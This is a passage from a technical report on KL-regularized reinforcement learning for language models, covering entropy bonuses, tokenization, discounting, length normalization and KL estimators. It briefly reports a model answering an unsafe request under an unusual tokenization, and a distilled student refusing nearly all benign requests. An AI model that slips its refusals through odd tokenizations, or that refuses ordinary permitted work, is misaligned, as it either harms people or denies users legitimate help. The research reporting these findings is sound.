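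The number of paths n to a partial object is the sum of the counts for its immediate predecessors, so in principle it can be computed exactly. For most realistic problems the table of counts is too large, so the 2023 paper trains a network to estimate ln n. This quantity is also the soft value for an agent that takes objects apart and whose only reward is the entropy bonus.

*Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Naumov and colleagues, 2023) avoids counting paths by fixing a backward policy, which gives the probability of each possible last step given the object it produced. The agent earns the logarithm of this probability as an extra reward at every step. For any finished object, the backward probabilities of all its construction paths sum to one, so the object's total weight is R(x) however many paths there are. The *Generative Flow Networks* (2025) thesis describes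 two backward policies. One treats all predecessors as equally likely, and the other weights them by their path counts, which makes the paths as varied as possible.

The logarithms in the extra reward must be multiplied by the entropy coefficient, or some bias remains. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute earlier poor results for entropy-regularized agents to missing corrections and mismatched coefficients. After fixing both problems, they found that their agent discovered more distinct high-reward molecules than three standard GFlowNet methods. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) uses the same formulation.

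Even this correction fails if the software counts identical partial objects as different. In a symmetric molecule, attaching an atom at either of two equivalent positions gives the same result. Kim, Lee and Oh (2025), in *Symmetry-Aware GFlowNets*, show that ignoring such equivalences biases atom-by-atom construction towards molecules with few symmetries, and fragment-based construction towards symmetric fragments. In ZINC250k, a standard dataset, 18% of molecules have four or more symmetries. For atom-by-atom construction, Kim and colleagues multiply the final reward by the molecule's number of symmetries. One correction at the end is enough because the step-by-step factors cancel, much as intermediate soft values do.

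Path corrections make the reference independent of the routes, but we must still decide which outcomes count as different. The 35.5% in the two-step example comes from counting the 99 failures as 99 outcomes. If we count them as a single outcome, "the plan did not happen", and use a uniform reference over the two outcomes, the learned policy gives the plan a probability of 98%. For text, we must also decide whether two token spellings of the same sentence are one outcome or two.

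### Entropy bonuses over a vocabulary

*TRE* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical language model vocabulary at about 150,000 tokens, so under a uniform reference each token of a fixed text adds ln 150,000 = 11.9 nats to the KL divergence. The 1,000-token plan with a KL divergence of about 8 nats relative to a language model would have one of 11,900 nats relative to a uniform reference. With this reference, the KL penalty does grow with a plan's length, because each token is one of 150,000 equally likely options.

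*On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) includes a similar quantity in a bound on the reward lost in training. For responses of H tokens from a vocabulary of size A, with K optimal responses, an entropy coefficient of λ can increase this loss by up to λ × (H × ln A − ln K). The expression in brackets is the KL divergence from the uniform reference of a policy that picks uniformly among the optimal responses. The actual loss may be much smaller. In a synthetic test with 100,000 actions, an entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 were optimal but gave no gain when five or fewer were.

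Adding an entropy bonus to a KL penalty towards a language model flattens the reference. If both have the coefficient beta, the best policy is the same as under a single penalty with coefficient 2 beta towards a reference proportional to the square root of the original probabilities. Suppose the original gives one sensible token a probability of 0.9999 and spreads the remaining 0.0001 evenly over 100,000 nonsense tokens. After taking square roots and renormalizing, the nonsense tokens together have 76% of the probability. Real bonuses are much smaller, but the example shows how tokens with negligible individual probabilities can together take up most of the distribution when the objective rewards entropy.

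Small amounts of probability on tail tokens add up over a long output. Huang and colleagues point out that if each token has a probability ε of being invalid, a text of T tokens stays valid with probability (1 − ε)^T. For ε = 0.001, that is 60% at 512 tokens and under 2% at 4,096. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, small entropy bonuses helped with a limit of 512 tokens, but every bonus they tried hurt at 4,096 and above. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with a target number, the largest bonus lowered accuracy by 30 points with a limit of 32 tokens and by 64 points, to about zero, with a limit of 512.

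One remedy is to compute the entropy only over tokens that the model already finds plausible, such as the top two, and to multiply it by ln 150,000 divided by the logarithm of the number of tokens kept. This gives the bonus the same maximum wherever more than one token is kept, as in the decoupled regularizers. Excluding implausible tokens also stops the bonus from pushing the policy towards nonsense. In effect, the pretrained model again helps to decide which actions the bonus covers.

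Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models*, found that training with an entropy bonus over the full vocabulary can be sensitive to the bonus's coefficient. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, a coefficient of 0.001 was harmless, but 0.005 made the model's distribution over the first token nearly uniform within 40 training steps. Across five mathematics benchmarks, majority votes among the model's answers were right 48.7% of the time without a bonus, 49.2% with an ordinary bonus and 54.6% with a bonus restricted to plausible tokens. The restricted version also applied the bonus only at the most uncertain positions and held entropy near its starting level, so the gain may not come from excluding implausible tokens alone. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports strong results both with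 and without entropy bonuses and describes their role in training language models as unsettled.

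## When does tokenization matter?

Tokenization can change what a policy learns in two ways. A text or command usually has many possible token sequences, and its KL penalty depends on how many of them the policy can use. Some training objectives also depend on the number of tokens, for example by discounting a reward at every token, so the same behaviour gets a different value when it takes more tokens to write.

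### Many wordings of one plan

An agent can often carry out the same operation with different outputs. Mu and colleagues give the example of a query that a model can write either as a JSON object or as a function call. The chain rule, with the meaning of an output as the first step and its wording as the second, gives

KL(outputs) = KL(meanings) + expected KL(wordings given the meaning)

If the reward depends only on the meaning, the mix of wordings affects only the last term. The best policy therefore keeps the reference's mix, which makes that term zero.

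Suppose the plan in the two-step example has 100 wordings, each with a reference probability of 0.0001, for a total of 0.01. If a grader accepts any of them, a policy that always succeeds can have a KL divergence from the reference of as little as 4.6 nats. If the grader accepts only one, the policy must always write that exact text, which raises the divergence to 9.2 nats. The table shows how often the best policy succeeds when the reward is 4 beta.

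| Wordings the grader accepts | KL cost (nats) | Best policy's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 35.5% |
| 50 | 5.3 | 21.5% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.2% |
| 1 | 9.2 | 0.5% |

A strict output format can therefore give a plan a large KL penalty. Describing the format in the prompt removes most of this penalty if it makes the reference policy likely to follow it.

Mu and colleagues' proof requires all wordings of a meaning to have the same reward, consequences and discount. A reward that penalizes each token breaks this condition and shifts the best policy towards short wordings. The condition also fails when a wording stays in the agent's context and helps or hinders its later steps, because the wordings then have different soft values. Outputs that the software cannot parse need a meaning of their own, such as "failed command", because leaving them out would change the policy under study.

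### Many tokenizations of one string

Even an exact string can be split into tokens in several ways. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by starting from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens. To encode a text, the tokenizer applies these merges in the same order, producing one "canonical" tokenization. But the shorter pieces stay in the vocabulary, so a model that normally writes "The" as one token can also write "T" and then "he". The number of alternatives grows exponentially with the text's length. In *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024) count more than 10^267 tokenizations of their abstract.

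The reference's probability of a string is the sum of the probabilities of all its tokenizations. Geh and colleagues prove that computing this sum is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle with many true-or-false variables. They encode such a puzzle as a string. Each variable becomes the letters "abc", which the model can split into "a" and "bc" for true or "ab" and "c" for false. These letters are followed by one "d" for each condition of the puzzle, and the model gives a "d" a higher probability if the earlier splits satisfy its condition. The string's total probability then depends on how many solutions exist. Finding the most likely tokenization is also hard (NP-complete).

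Training does not need this sum. The penalty uses only the probabilities of the tokens that the policy samples, and by the decomposition above, the best policy over token sequences is also the best policy over strings. Researchers do need the sum to measure how much probability the alternatives carry, and they estimate it by sampling.

*Should you marginalize over possible tokenizations?* (Chirkova, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) scored 800-token passages with GPT-2 and the multilingual model BLOOM. Including alternative tokenizations usually changed the log-likelihood by less than 0.5%, and by 2% at most. On Wikipedia text, the canonical tokenization had over 99.9% of the probability for 90% of text blocks, which are roughly words. It had less than half the probability for 0.7% of blocks, mostly rare words such as "temnospondyls".

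A small percentage of a long text's log-likelihood can still be several nats. GPT-2's gap on Wikipedia was 0.005 bits per character, which is 16 bits, or 11 nats, for an 800-token passage at about four characters per token. If a policy always reproduced such a passage in canonical tokens, its KL divergence would be 11 nats higher than if it were free to vary the tokens. The passage itself would account for about 2,450 nats in either case.

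With somewhat newer models, Geh and colleagues found that the canonical probability of question-answering text was practically indistinguishable from the total over all tokenizations. They also found exceptions, such as the string "Hypnopaturist", for which the canonical tokenization had 0.04% of the probability and one alternative had 99.5%.

Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*, measured how often a model's entire output is canonical. Their estimates imply that 35% to 57% of outputs are canonical when Llama models of 1 to 8 billion parameters write without a prompt. If a policy is the reference model restricted to canonical outputs, its KL divergence from the reference is the negative logarithm of this share, or about 0.6 to 1.0 nats per output. Geh and colleagues found that most non-canonical samples were not English, and that many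 contained code or Unicode characters.

The canonical share is much closer to 100% on the tasks that researchers use for reinforcement learning. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, sampled 2,048 answers from each of four models in each of three settings, covering addition and grade-school math problems. At most 5.2% of the answers in any setting were non-canonical, and for three of the models it was at most 0.4%. Avoiding non-canonical tokens would add 0.05 nats of KL divergence in the worst of these settings, which is a penalty of 0.002 units of reward at a beta of 0.04. On such tasks, being able to vary the tokenization matters far less than being able to vary the wording.

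An unusual tokenization could also matter by changing what the model writes next. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) tested language models on non-canonical tokenizations of their inputs and found the models robust. Dong and Qin cite an exception from other research, in which a model answered an unsafe request under an unusual tokenization but refused it under the canonical one.

### When the trainer encodes the text again

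Agent software usually passes messages as text. If the trainer converts that text back into tokens, it may compute an update for tokens that the policy never sampled. For example, a policy may write "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", while the tokenizer encodes it as "HAV" and "ING". *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on training software, warns that such an update is computed for "a trajectory that never occurred" and can degrade the policy.

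Several systems now keep the original tokens. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a pipeline that carries token IDs from generation to training and encodes only new messages, such as tool results. *Polar* (2026) does the same for agents that run inside other developers' software, by copying the generated tokens from the model server's responses. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) describes storing the sampled tokens and reusing them in the next prompt whenever the prompt's text exactly matches the stored history.

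Dong and Qin measured how far splitting tokens differently shifts a single training update. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on three-digit addition and split one random token in each answer, about one token in 25, without changing the text or the reward. This shifted the update 0.56 times as far as replacing the whole batch of eight answers did. Splitting the earliest possible token shifted it 1.65 times as far as splitting the latest. The shifts partly shared a direction across batches, so their effects could add up over training.

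Real pipelines change far fewer tokens than Dong and Qin's experiments did. Encoding the text of their samples again altered at most 0.08% of tokens, compared with 3% in their mildest experiment. They also compared 18 pairs of training runs on fixed answers to math problems, splitting a tenth of the tokens in one run of each pair. The run with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8. Keeping the sampled tokens is a sensible precaution, but these results give little evidence that changing tokens does harm at the rates that occur in practice.

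Dong and Qin also prove that tokenization can affect learning even when two models start with the same probabilities for every string. For example, suppose two models generate the strings aa, ab, ba and bb. One treats each string as a single token and stores four scores in one table. The other writes one character at a time and has a separate table for each prefix. Both start with a probability of 0.3 for ba and 0.1 for bb, and training then reinforces a sample of ab with a step size of 1.

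In the single-table model, the update on a sample of ab lowers the score of every other string in proportion to its probability, so the odds of ba to bb fall from 3 to about 2.5. In the character model, these odds stay at 3 because they depend only on the table for the prefix b, which the sample does not change. Reweighting the steps makes the two models agree only if the weight is zero. REINFORCE gives the same update for whole outputs and for tokens when the underlying model is the same, but these two models have different parameters. Both still have the same best policy under a KL penalty, so tokenization changes only the path of training.

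### Discounting at every token

If every token counts as a step of delay and each step multiplies the reward by 0.99, an action keeps 95% of its value when it takes 5 tokens to write and 61% when it takes 50. The objective therefore favours the short version even if both run the same command. With a reward of 4 beta, their discounted values are 3.80 beta and 2.42 beta, so the ratio of the short version's probability to the long version's is four times as high under the best policy as under the reference.

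The discount compounds over a plan. Suppose each step in the two-step example begins with its one real choice and the remaining tokens follow automatically. A longer first step then discounts the soft value after it more heavily, and a longer second step does the same to the final reward.

| Tokens per step | Discount over one step | Best policy's probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Any number, no discount | 1 | 35.5% |
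| 5 | 0.951 | 29.6% |
| 50 | 0.605 | 8.1% |

The plan's reference probability is 0.01 in every row, so per-token discounting suppresses plans that take many tokens to carry out, even when those tokens are entirely predictable.

*Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition* (Wen, Wan and colleagues, 2024) derives the error that per-token discounting causes when agents receive rewards only after complete actions. For a single action of n tokens with reward R, the value at token j should be R, but a per-token discount of γ makes it γ^(n−j) × R. Early tokens therefore receive too little credit, and the shortfall grows with the length of the action. The paper applies no discount within an action and the ordinary discount between actions. An action's value then doesn't depend on how many tokens it takes, and the agent still has a reason to finish in fewer actions.

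The experiments compared this remedy with per-token discounting in a cooking game and simulated household tasks, where an action has 5 to 10 tokens, and in data-science programming, where it can have 128. The remedy did better in all three settings and had a consistently larger advantage in programming, as the formula predicts. In a household task with a discount of 0.95 between actions, lowering the discount inside actions in stages from 0.95 to 0.5 made performance progressively worse. Removing the discount between actions also hurt performance, so turning off all discounting was not a good substitute for the remedy.

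A third method in the comparison, TWOSOME, treats a command as one action but ranks the available commands by their average log-probability per token, so a one-token command with probability 0.1 gets the same score as a two-token command with probability 0.01. This removes a disadvantage of long commands by changing their relative probabilities, whereas Wen and colleagues' remedy does not change the model's probabilities. TWOSOME reached similar final performance in the cooking and household tasks but learned more slowly.

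*Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (Wen, Liao and colleagues, 2024) introduces ETPO, a method that adds a KL penalty towards the original model, learns a soft value for each token, and discounts only when an action ends. In tests on 14 datasets, a 7-billion-parameter code model wrote programs to classify data. Working programs scored between 0 and 1, and programs that failed to run scored −1. The best program found within 500 interactions scored 0.809 on average with ETPO, 0.801 with a version of PPO that gave every token in an action the same credit, and 0.797 without training.

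These margins are small, and a single dataset accounts for more than a third of ETPO's lead over PPO. PPO also improved faster at first but then became unstable. The two methods differ in how they estimate returns and update the policy, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of discounting. The ablation in the household task is better evidence for it.

### Averaging over an output's length

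Dividing a KL penalty by the number of tokens weakens it for long outputs. If T(y) is the length of output y and B is the coefficient of the averaged penalty, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

π(y) = ref(y) × exp( T(y) × (r(y) + λ) / B − 1 )

As before, λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, but length now appears in the exponent. For outputs with the highest reward, r(y) + λ is positive, since otherwise every output would be less likely than under the reference. If two successful wordings are equally likely under the reference, the best policy therefore assigns a higher probability to the longer one.

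In the two-step example, setting B to 10 beta gives 10-token outputs the same penalty as before. The result then depends on the lengths of both the plan and its alternatives.

| Length of the plan | Length of all other outputs | Best policy's probability of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 10 tokens | 35.5% |
| 50 tokens | 10 tokens | 98.0% |
| 10 tokens | 50 tokens | 23.3% |

Averaging the penalty thus has the opposite effect to a per-token discount, since it makes long successful plans more likely.

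Some methods, including GRPO, also divide the credit for the reward by the answer's length. Whether this changes the optimum depends on the kind of loss. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, trains a policy by regression, fitting each response's log ratio to the value in the exponential formula. A policy that matches every response exactly has zero error under any positive weights, so dividing by length does not change the optimum. If the model cannot match every response, an error on a 100-token response counts ten times as much as an equal error on a 1,000-token one.

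Policy-gradient updates do not have this protection. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives an example with no KL penalty in which dividing by length makes the policy fail more often. The policy chooses among three outcomes:

| Outcome | Tokens or steps | Reward | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Short success | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
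| Long success | 100 | 1 | 0.8 |

The short success has 100 times the weight of the long one, so the expected update sharply raises the short success's score. The probability it gains comes mostly from the long success, whose score falls faster than failure's, and the overall probability of failure rises slightly. With these starting probabilities, this reversal occurs only if the other outcomes are more than about 33 times as long as the short success. Lengths must vary among the successes or among the failures, not just between the two groups.

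The harm from length normalization may be temporary. In Schwab's simulation of a branching process, length-normalized training first lost reward, then recovered and overtook training without normalization. Removing the normalization also has a drawback, because long answers then contribute more terms to the update. Dong and Qin cite a proof by Ding and colleagues that, when the reward comes only at the end, no length-based weighting can both keep the gradient unbiased and make it independent of length.

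Length can also affect learning through how a method standardizes rewards. Many methods calculate an attempt's credit by subtracting the mean reward of several attempts at the same task and dividing by the standard deviation. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines the effect of calculating these statistics over turns instead of attempts. Suppose four attempts succeed in 5 turns each and four fail in 15 turns each. Counting attempts gives successes a credit of +1 and failures −1. Counting turns changes the credits to +1.73 and −0.58, because successes look rarer when they account for only a quarter of the turns. If the successes take 15 turns and the failures take 5, the credits are +0.58 and −1.73, which weakens the encouragement for plans that need many turns.

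*ReSPO* (2026) describes a related problem in GSPO, a method that corrects for data sampled from an older policy. The exact correction weights each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. GSPO instead uses the T-th root of this ratio, where T is the number of tokens, to keep the weights from varying too much. If a response has become 7.4 times as likely, its weight is 1.22 if it has 10 tokens but 1.002 if it has 1,000, so the correction almost disappears for long responses.

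## Does the training penalty charge a token for what comes after it?

This depends on where the training code puts the penalty. If the code subtracts the log ratio from the reward, a token gets less credit when it leads to later tokens that are unlikely under the reference policy. If the code adds a KL term to the loss at each token, as GRPO does, the penalty's effect on a token's update depends only on the divergence at that token. By the chain rule, the penalty has the same value in both cases, but the gradients differ, and so can the policies that training produces.

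### Two gradients for the same penalty

ρ_t denotes the log ratio at token t, ln( π(y_t | s_t) / ref(y_t | s_t) ). The penalty on a sampled output is beta times the sum of its log ratios. Changing the policy's parameters alters the expected sum because it changes both the log ratios of each output and the probability of sampling it.

The change in the log ratios averages to zero. Since the reference is fixed, the gradient of an output's log ratio is just the gradient of ln π(y). Averaged over the policy's outputs, this equals the gradient of their total probability, which is always one. Only the change in which outputs the policy writes remains:

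gradient of KL = expected value of ( sum over t of ρ_t ) × ( sum over t of gradient of ln π(y_t | s_t) )

Multiplying out the brackets pairs every token's gradient with every token's log ratio. If the log ratio belongs to an earlier token, the pair averages to zero, because the prefix already fixes that ratio and the current token's gradient averages to zero given the prefix. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, derive what is left:

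sequence-level penalty: expected sum over t of ( ρ_t + ρ_(t+1) + … + ρ_T ) × gradient of ln π(y_t | s_t)

Here T is the last token. Subtracting the log ratios from the reward gives this gradient on average, since a policy-gradient method multiplies each token's gradient by everything that arrives from that token onward. A KL term in the loss works differently. The software differentiates the divergence at each token and treats the prefix as given, so even a correct derivative contains only the token's own log ratio:

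local penalty: expected sum over t of ρ_t × gradient of ln π(y_t | s_t)

The local version omits a token's effect on the prefixes that the policy reaches later. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) show that the sequence-level gradient at a token exactly equals the gradient of a local penalty towards an altered reference that accounts for this effect. The altered reference is each token's reference probability multiplied by exp(−D) and then normalized, where D is the KL divergence still to come after that token under the current policy.

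### The two-step example with a local penalty

In the two-step example, suppose training uses the full gradient for the reward, so the first step gets credit for the reward after the second, but uses a local penalty, which ignores later steps. No step follows the second, so its penalty is unchanged and the policy still takes it 85.8% of the time after the first.

At the first step, however, the local penalty leaves out the 1.58 beta penalty still to come, so taking the step is worth 3.43 beta instead of 1.85 beta. Its weight is therefore 0.1 × e^3.43 = 3.10 instead of 0.636, while the weight of not taking it is 0.9. The policy takes the first step 77.5% of the time and completes the plan 66.5% of the time, whereas the true optimum completes the plan 35.5% of the time.

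On the original objective, this policy scores 0.16 beta, while the best policy scores 0.43 beta. This policy earns more reward, but its divergence from the reference is 2.50 nats, compared with 0.99 for the best policy.

With a local penalty, the division of a plan into steps changes the result even though the joint reference probability stays at 0.01:

| Division | Reference probabilities | Sequence-level penalty | Local penalty |
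|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 0.01 | 35.5% | 35.5% |
| Two unequal steps | 0.5, 0.02 | 35.5% | 47.0% |
| Two equal steps | 0.1, 0.1 | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Four equal steps | 0.316 each | 35.5% | 81.8% |

A local penalty also favours plans that depart from the reference late over equally good plans that depart early. Suppose that besides the two-step plan there is another that also earns 4 beta and has a joint reference probability of 0.01, but only its first step is unlikely. Under a sequence-level penalty, the best policy follows each plan 26.4% of the time. Under a local penalty, it follows the early-departing plan 12.0% of the time and the two-step plan 58.7% of the time. The two-step plan is 4.9 (e^1.58) times as likely because the penalty at the first step doesn't include the 1.58 nats of divergence at the second.

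The effect is much larger for long plans. At a beta of 0.04, the best policy follows the twelve-step plan from the first section, which has a reward of 25 beta, only 7% of the time. Under a local penalty, each step has a penalty of at most 2.3 beta and an expected reward of almost 25 beta, so a policy at the resting point would fail to follow the plan less than twice in a billion attempts. The simple argument about long plans predicts that the penalty suppresses them, but once training has found such a plan, a local penalty does almost nothing to limit its length.

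These figures assume that the policy can set its probabilities in each situation separately. A neural network shares parameters between situations, so an update for the second step also changes its probabilities at the first. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) add in *A Comedy of Estimators* that updates can be unstable when they do not follow the gradient of the intended objective. The effect should usually have the same direction in a network, but its size may differ.

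### Why a good estimate of KL can give a bad gradient

Computing the exact divergence at a token means storing the probabilities of the whole vocabulary for both models, so most training code estimates it from the sampled token alone. Three estimators are common. They go by the names k1, k2 and k3, and their formulas are

k1 = ln(π/ref)

k2 = ½ × ( ln(π/ref) )²

k3 = ref/π − 1 + ln(π/ref)

The averages of k1 and k3 both equal the KL divergence, since ref/π averages to one under the policy. Unlike k1, k3 is never negative, and it usually varies less, which makes it attractive as a measurement. The average of k2 is close to the KL divergence only when the two policies are similar.

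An accurate KL estimator can still give a wrong gradient, because changing the policy changes both the value the formula gives for each sample and how likely each sample is to be drawn. Differentiating the estimator as a loss term accounts only for the first effect, while putting it in the reward accounts only for the second.

In the two-answer example from the start of the report, the divergence is 0.51 nats once the policy has moved from the reference to an even split. The divergence's gradient with respect to the unusual answer's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is 0.55. Because this gradient is positive, the penalty lowers that score.

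| Estimator | Average value | Average gradient in the loss | Average gradient in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.55 |
| k2 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| k3 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.15 |

Putting k1 in the reward or k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient. Putting k1 in the loss gives an average gradient of zero, so it adds only noise. For both k1 and k3, the gradients from placing the estimator in the reward and in the loss add up to the correct 0.55. Shah and colleagues point out that using an unbiased estimator in both places therefore recovers the full gradient, as long as the samples come from the current policy.

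In longer outputs, using k2 in the loss gives the correct gradient of each token's divergence but omits that token's effect on the divergence at later tokens. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) constructs two estimators with both the right value and the right gradient at each token, but they have the same omission. Each multiplies an estimate by the token's probability divided by a frozen copy of that probability. This ratio always equals one, but its gradient supplies the part missing from the estimate's own gradient at that token. Accounting for later tokens therefore requires a separate correction.

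GRPO puts k3 in the loss. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, suggest that such implementations may follow principles for measuring KL and overlook the term's job as a loss. As Tang and Munos show, the gradient of k3 is that of the divergence with its arguments swapped, KL(ref ‖ π). For a single choice, the best policy under the swapped penalty is

π(y) = beta × ref(y) / ( λ − r(y) )

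where λ is a number that makes the probabilities sum to one. This penalty depends much less on how improbable a plan is. If a plan has reference probability q and everything else earns nothing, setting the plan's probability to one half in the formula gives a required reward of 2 beta × (1 − 2q). For a plan with a reference probability of one in ten billion, this is about 2 beta, whereas the usual penalty requires 23 beta. The swapped divergence measures how far the policy has reduced the probability of things the reference often does. Halving the probability of everything else costs only ln 2 = 0.69 nats, however rare the new behaviour was.

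The next table applies the different penalties to the two-step example, again with separate parameters for each situation.

| Penalty | First step | Second step, after the first | Whole plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward (sequence-level) | 41.4% | 85.8% | 35.5% |
| k2 in the loss (local) | 77.5% | 85.8% | 66.5% |
| k3 in the loss (local, swapped) | 72.4% | 78.2% | 56.6% |
| k1 in the loss (no penalty on average) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

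When k3 is used in the reward, it can even push the policy away from the reference. Suppose the policy gives the usual answer only 1% of the time, while the reference gives it 90% of the time. When the policy samples this answer, k1 is −4.5, so subtracting it from the reward adds a bonus that makes the answer more likely. But k3 is 90 − 1 − 4.5 = 84.5, so subtracting it makes the answer even less likely.

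All these results assume samples from the current policy. Samples from an older copy of it need extra weights, and *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies which weights each variant requires.

### Results with a task reward

Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 7,500 competition mathematics problems from MATH, with a reward for matching the right answer. At a beta of 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct log-ratio gradient gave about the same reward at any given KL divergence. They suggest that the policy stayed so close to the reference that the two directions of the divergence were nearly equal. With k1 in the loss, the policy diverged further for the same reward, as expected, because that term does not regularize.

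Shah and colleagues found larger differences at higher values of the penalty coefficient, beta. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same problems, with beta from 0.05 to 1. Using k1 in the loss made some runs unstable, and the stable runs performed about as well as training without a penalty. With k3 in the reward, training collapsed partly or completely at every beta they tried. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward gave better models.

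Using k1 in the reward instead of k3 in the loss gave Qwen, at a beta of 0.05, an average relative improvement of 6.21% on tasks similar to the training problems and 19.06% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. Llama improved more on the similar tasks (15.94%) than on the science questions (3.65%).

This comparison changes two things at once, because using k3 in the loss both swaps the divergence and leaves out later tokens. The same beta may also constrain the policy by different amounts in the two setups, and lower betas gave better results in both. Shah and colleagues checked whether the policies' entropy or their swapped divergence from the reference explained the gap, but neither did.

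A further test with Qwen at a beta of 0.1 gives some support for using the exact gradient. All three setups with the correct sequence-level gradient, including the one with k3 in both places, beat the setup with k3 only in the loss. No setup had a correct but local gradient, so the test does not show how much of the gain comes from counting later tokens.

Zhang and Ba recommend the opposite. They argue that a sequence-level penalty does not help when reasoning is long and the reward is reliable, because it penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it. Their method replaces the fixed reference with a moving average of the policy's past parameters. They tested it on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model that answers questions with a search engine.

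| Method | Reference | Penalty | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 5.9% |
| WARP | Moving average | Sequence-level | 10.6% |
| GRPO | Fixed | Local, k3 | 31.2% |
| GRPO with moving average | Moving average | Local, k3 | 34.8% |
| Method of Zhang and Ba | Moving average | Local, swapped, near-exact | 42.3% |

WARP, an earlier method for training from human feedback, is the only entry with a sequence-level penalty. It is a weak test of the penalty alone because it also has its own training procedure. The strength of the penalty may differ too. Zhang and Ba average their local penalty over tokens and use a beta of 0.001, whereas a penalty summed over a long output would be far stronger at the same beta. A fair comparison would use GRPO for both penalties, match their strength, and change only whether a token's update includes later log ratios.

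The method in the last row computes the divergence exactly over the 32 most likely tokens and samples only the remainder. This raised accuracy by 7.5 points over k3, twice the gain from the moving average. The unswapped version reached 36.4% on its own and 42.5% with an added term that moves probability towards less likely tokens. In this setting, noise in the estimate and the policy's entropy had large effects even though the penalty was local throughout.

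The three papers agree that a KL term in the loss gives at best the local part of the sequence-level gradient, and that using k3 in the loss changes which divergence is minimized. They disagree about which gradient trains better models, and none of their experiments with a task reward isolates the effect of later tokens.

### Results from distillation

The cleanest comparisons come from on-policy distillation, where a student model generates outputs and learns to match a teacher's probabilities on them. The teacher serves as the reference, and there is no other reward. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter student to match a 70-billion-parameter teacher on the MATH problems. Training with k3 in the loss reduced the usual KL divergence only slightly. The correct local gradient reduced it more, and the sequence-level gradient reduced it the most, especially with methods that lower that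 gradient's noise.

These results are mainly about speed. If a student can match its teacher exactly, every log ratio is zero at the end, so both gradients are zero too. With a task reward, the best policy keeps some divergence, so the two gradients can lead to different policies, as in the two-step example.

Counting later tokens does not always speed up learning. Strauss and colleagues analyse a task in which the student must choose left at every level of a binary tree. The teacher almost always goes left, but after a first step to the right it chooses at random. A student that starts by choosing at random therefore matches the teacher at every later level if it goes right first, and disagrees at every later level if it goes left first. As a result, the sequence-level gradient pushes the student towards going right first. For a tree of depth L, the number of updates needed to recover grows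 at least exponentially in L², while local training needs a number roughly proportional to L × ln L. In an experiment at depth 15, a small transformer trained with the sequence-level gradient made the same mistake and corrected it only after learning the later choices.

The same thing happened with language models. Strauss and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter student on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful and half benign. The teacher refused 17.5% of the benign requests, but the student trained with the sequence-level gradient refused nearly all of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so the student and teacher have little room to disagree on later tokens. Local training moved the student's refusal rates towards the teacher's. The tendency to favour responses with less disagreement later can also be useful, for instance when one of several ways to solve a problem leads to steps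 on which the student and teacher already agree.

This problem should be milder in ordinary KL-regularized training. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, so at first the two don't diverge after any first step. As the policy learns a rewarded but unusual second step, the sequence-level penalty begins to count against the first step that leads to it, but the reward from the second step counts in the first step's favour.

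*GR-OPD* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports better results from using later feedback. Across five pairs of Qwen3 models and six mathematics benchmarks, the method beat local distillation in every pair, by 10.9 and 11.5 percentage points in two of them. It gives every token in a response the same score, in which the weight of the teacher's feedback halves about every 69 tokens. It then subtracts part of the average score of responses to the same prompt. Without this subtraction, training on the discounted score failed in all five pairs, as responses grew towards the length limit and accuracy fell. Giving feedback from the whole response equal weight could also destabilize training. The gains therefore depend on both the use of later feedback and how the method controls the score.

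### When the difference is large enough to matter

For a plan that training has already found, the choice between a sequence-level and a local penalty matters most when beta times the plan's KL divergence is comparable to its reward. At a beta of 0.001, a plan with a KL divergence of 23 nats has a penalty of only 0.023. If that plan gets a reward of 1 and all others get 0, the best policy follows it almost always under either penalty. At such a small beta, performance differences are more likely to come from noise, stability or learning speed than from a difference between the optimal policies.

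At a beta of 0.04, the same plan's penalty is nearly as large as its reward, and one or two more unlikely steps are enough for the two penalties to lead to different behaviour. A developer may be relying on the KL penalty to keep a policy away from improbable sequences, for example because the reward model is unreliable there. A local penalty then gives much weaker protection than the stated objective implies.

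## What is lost when each token is adjusted without looking ahead?

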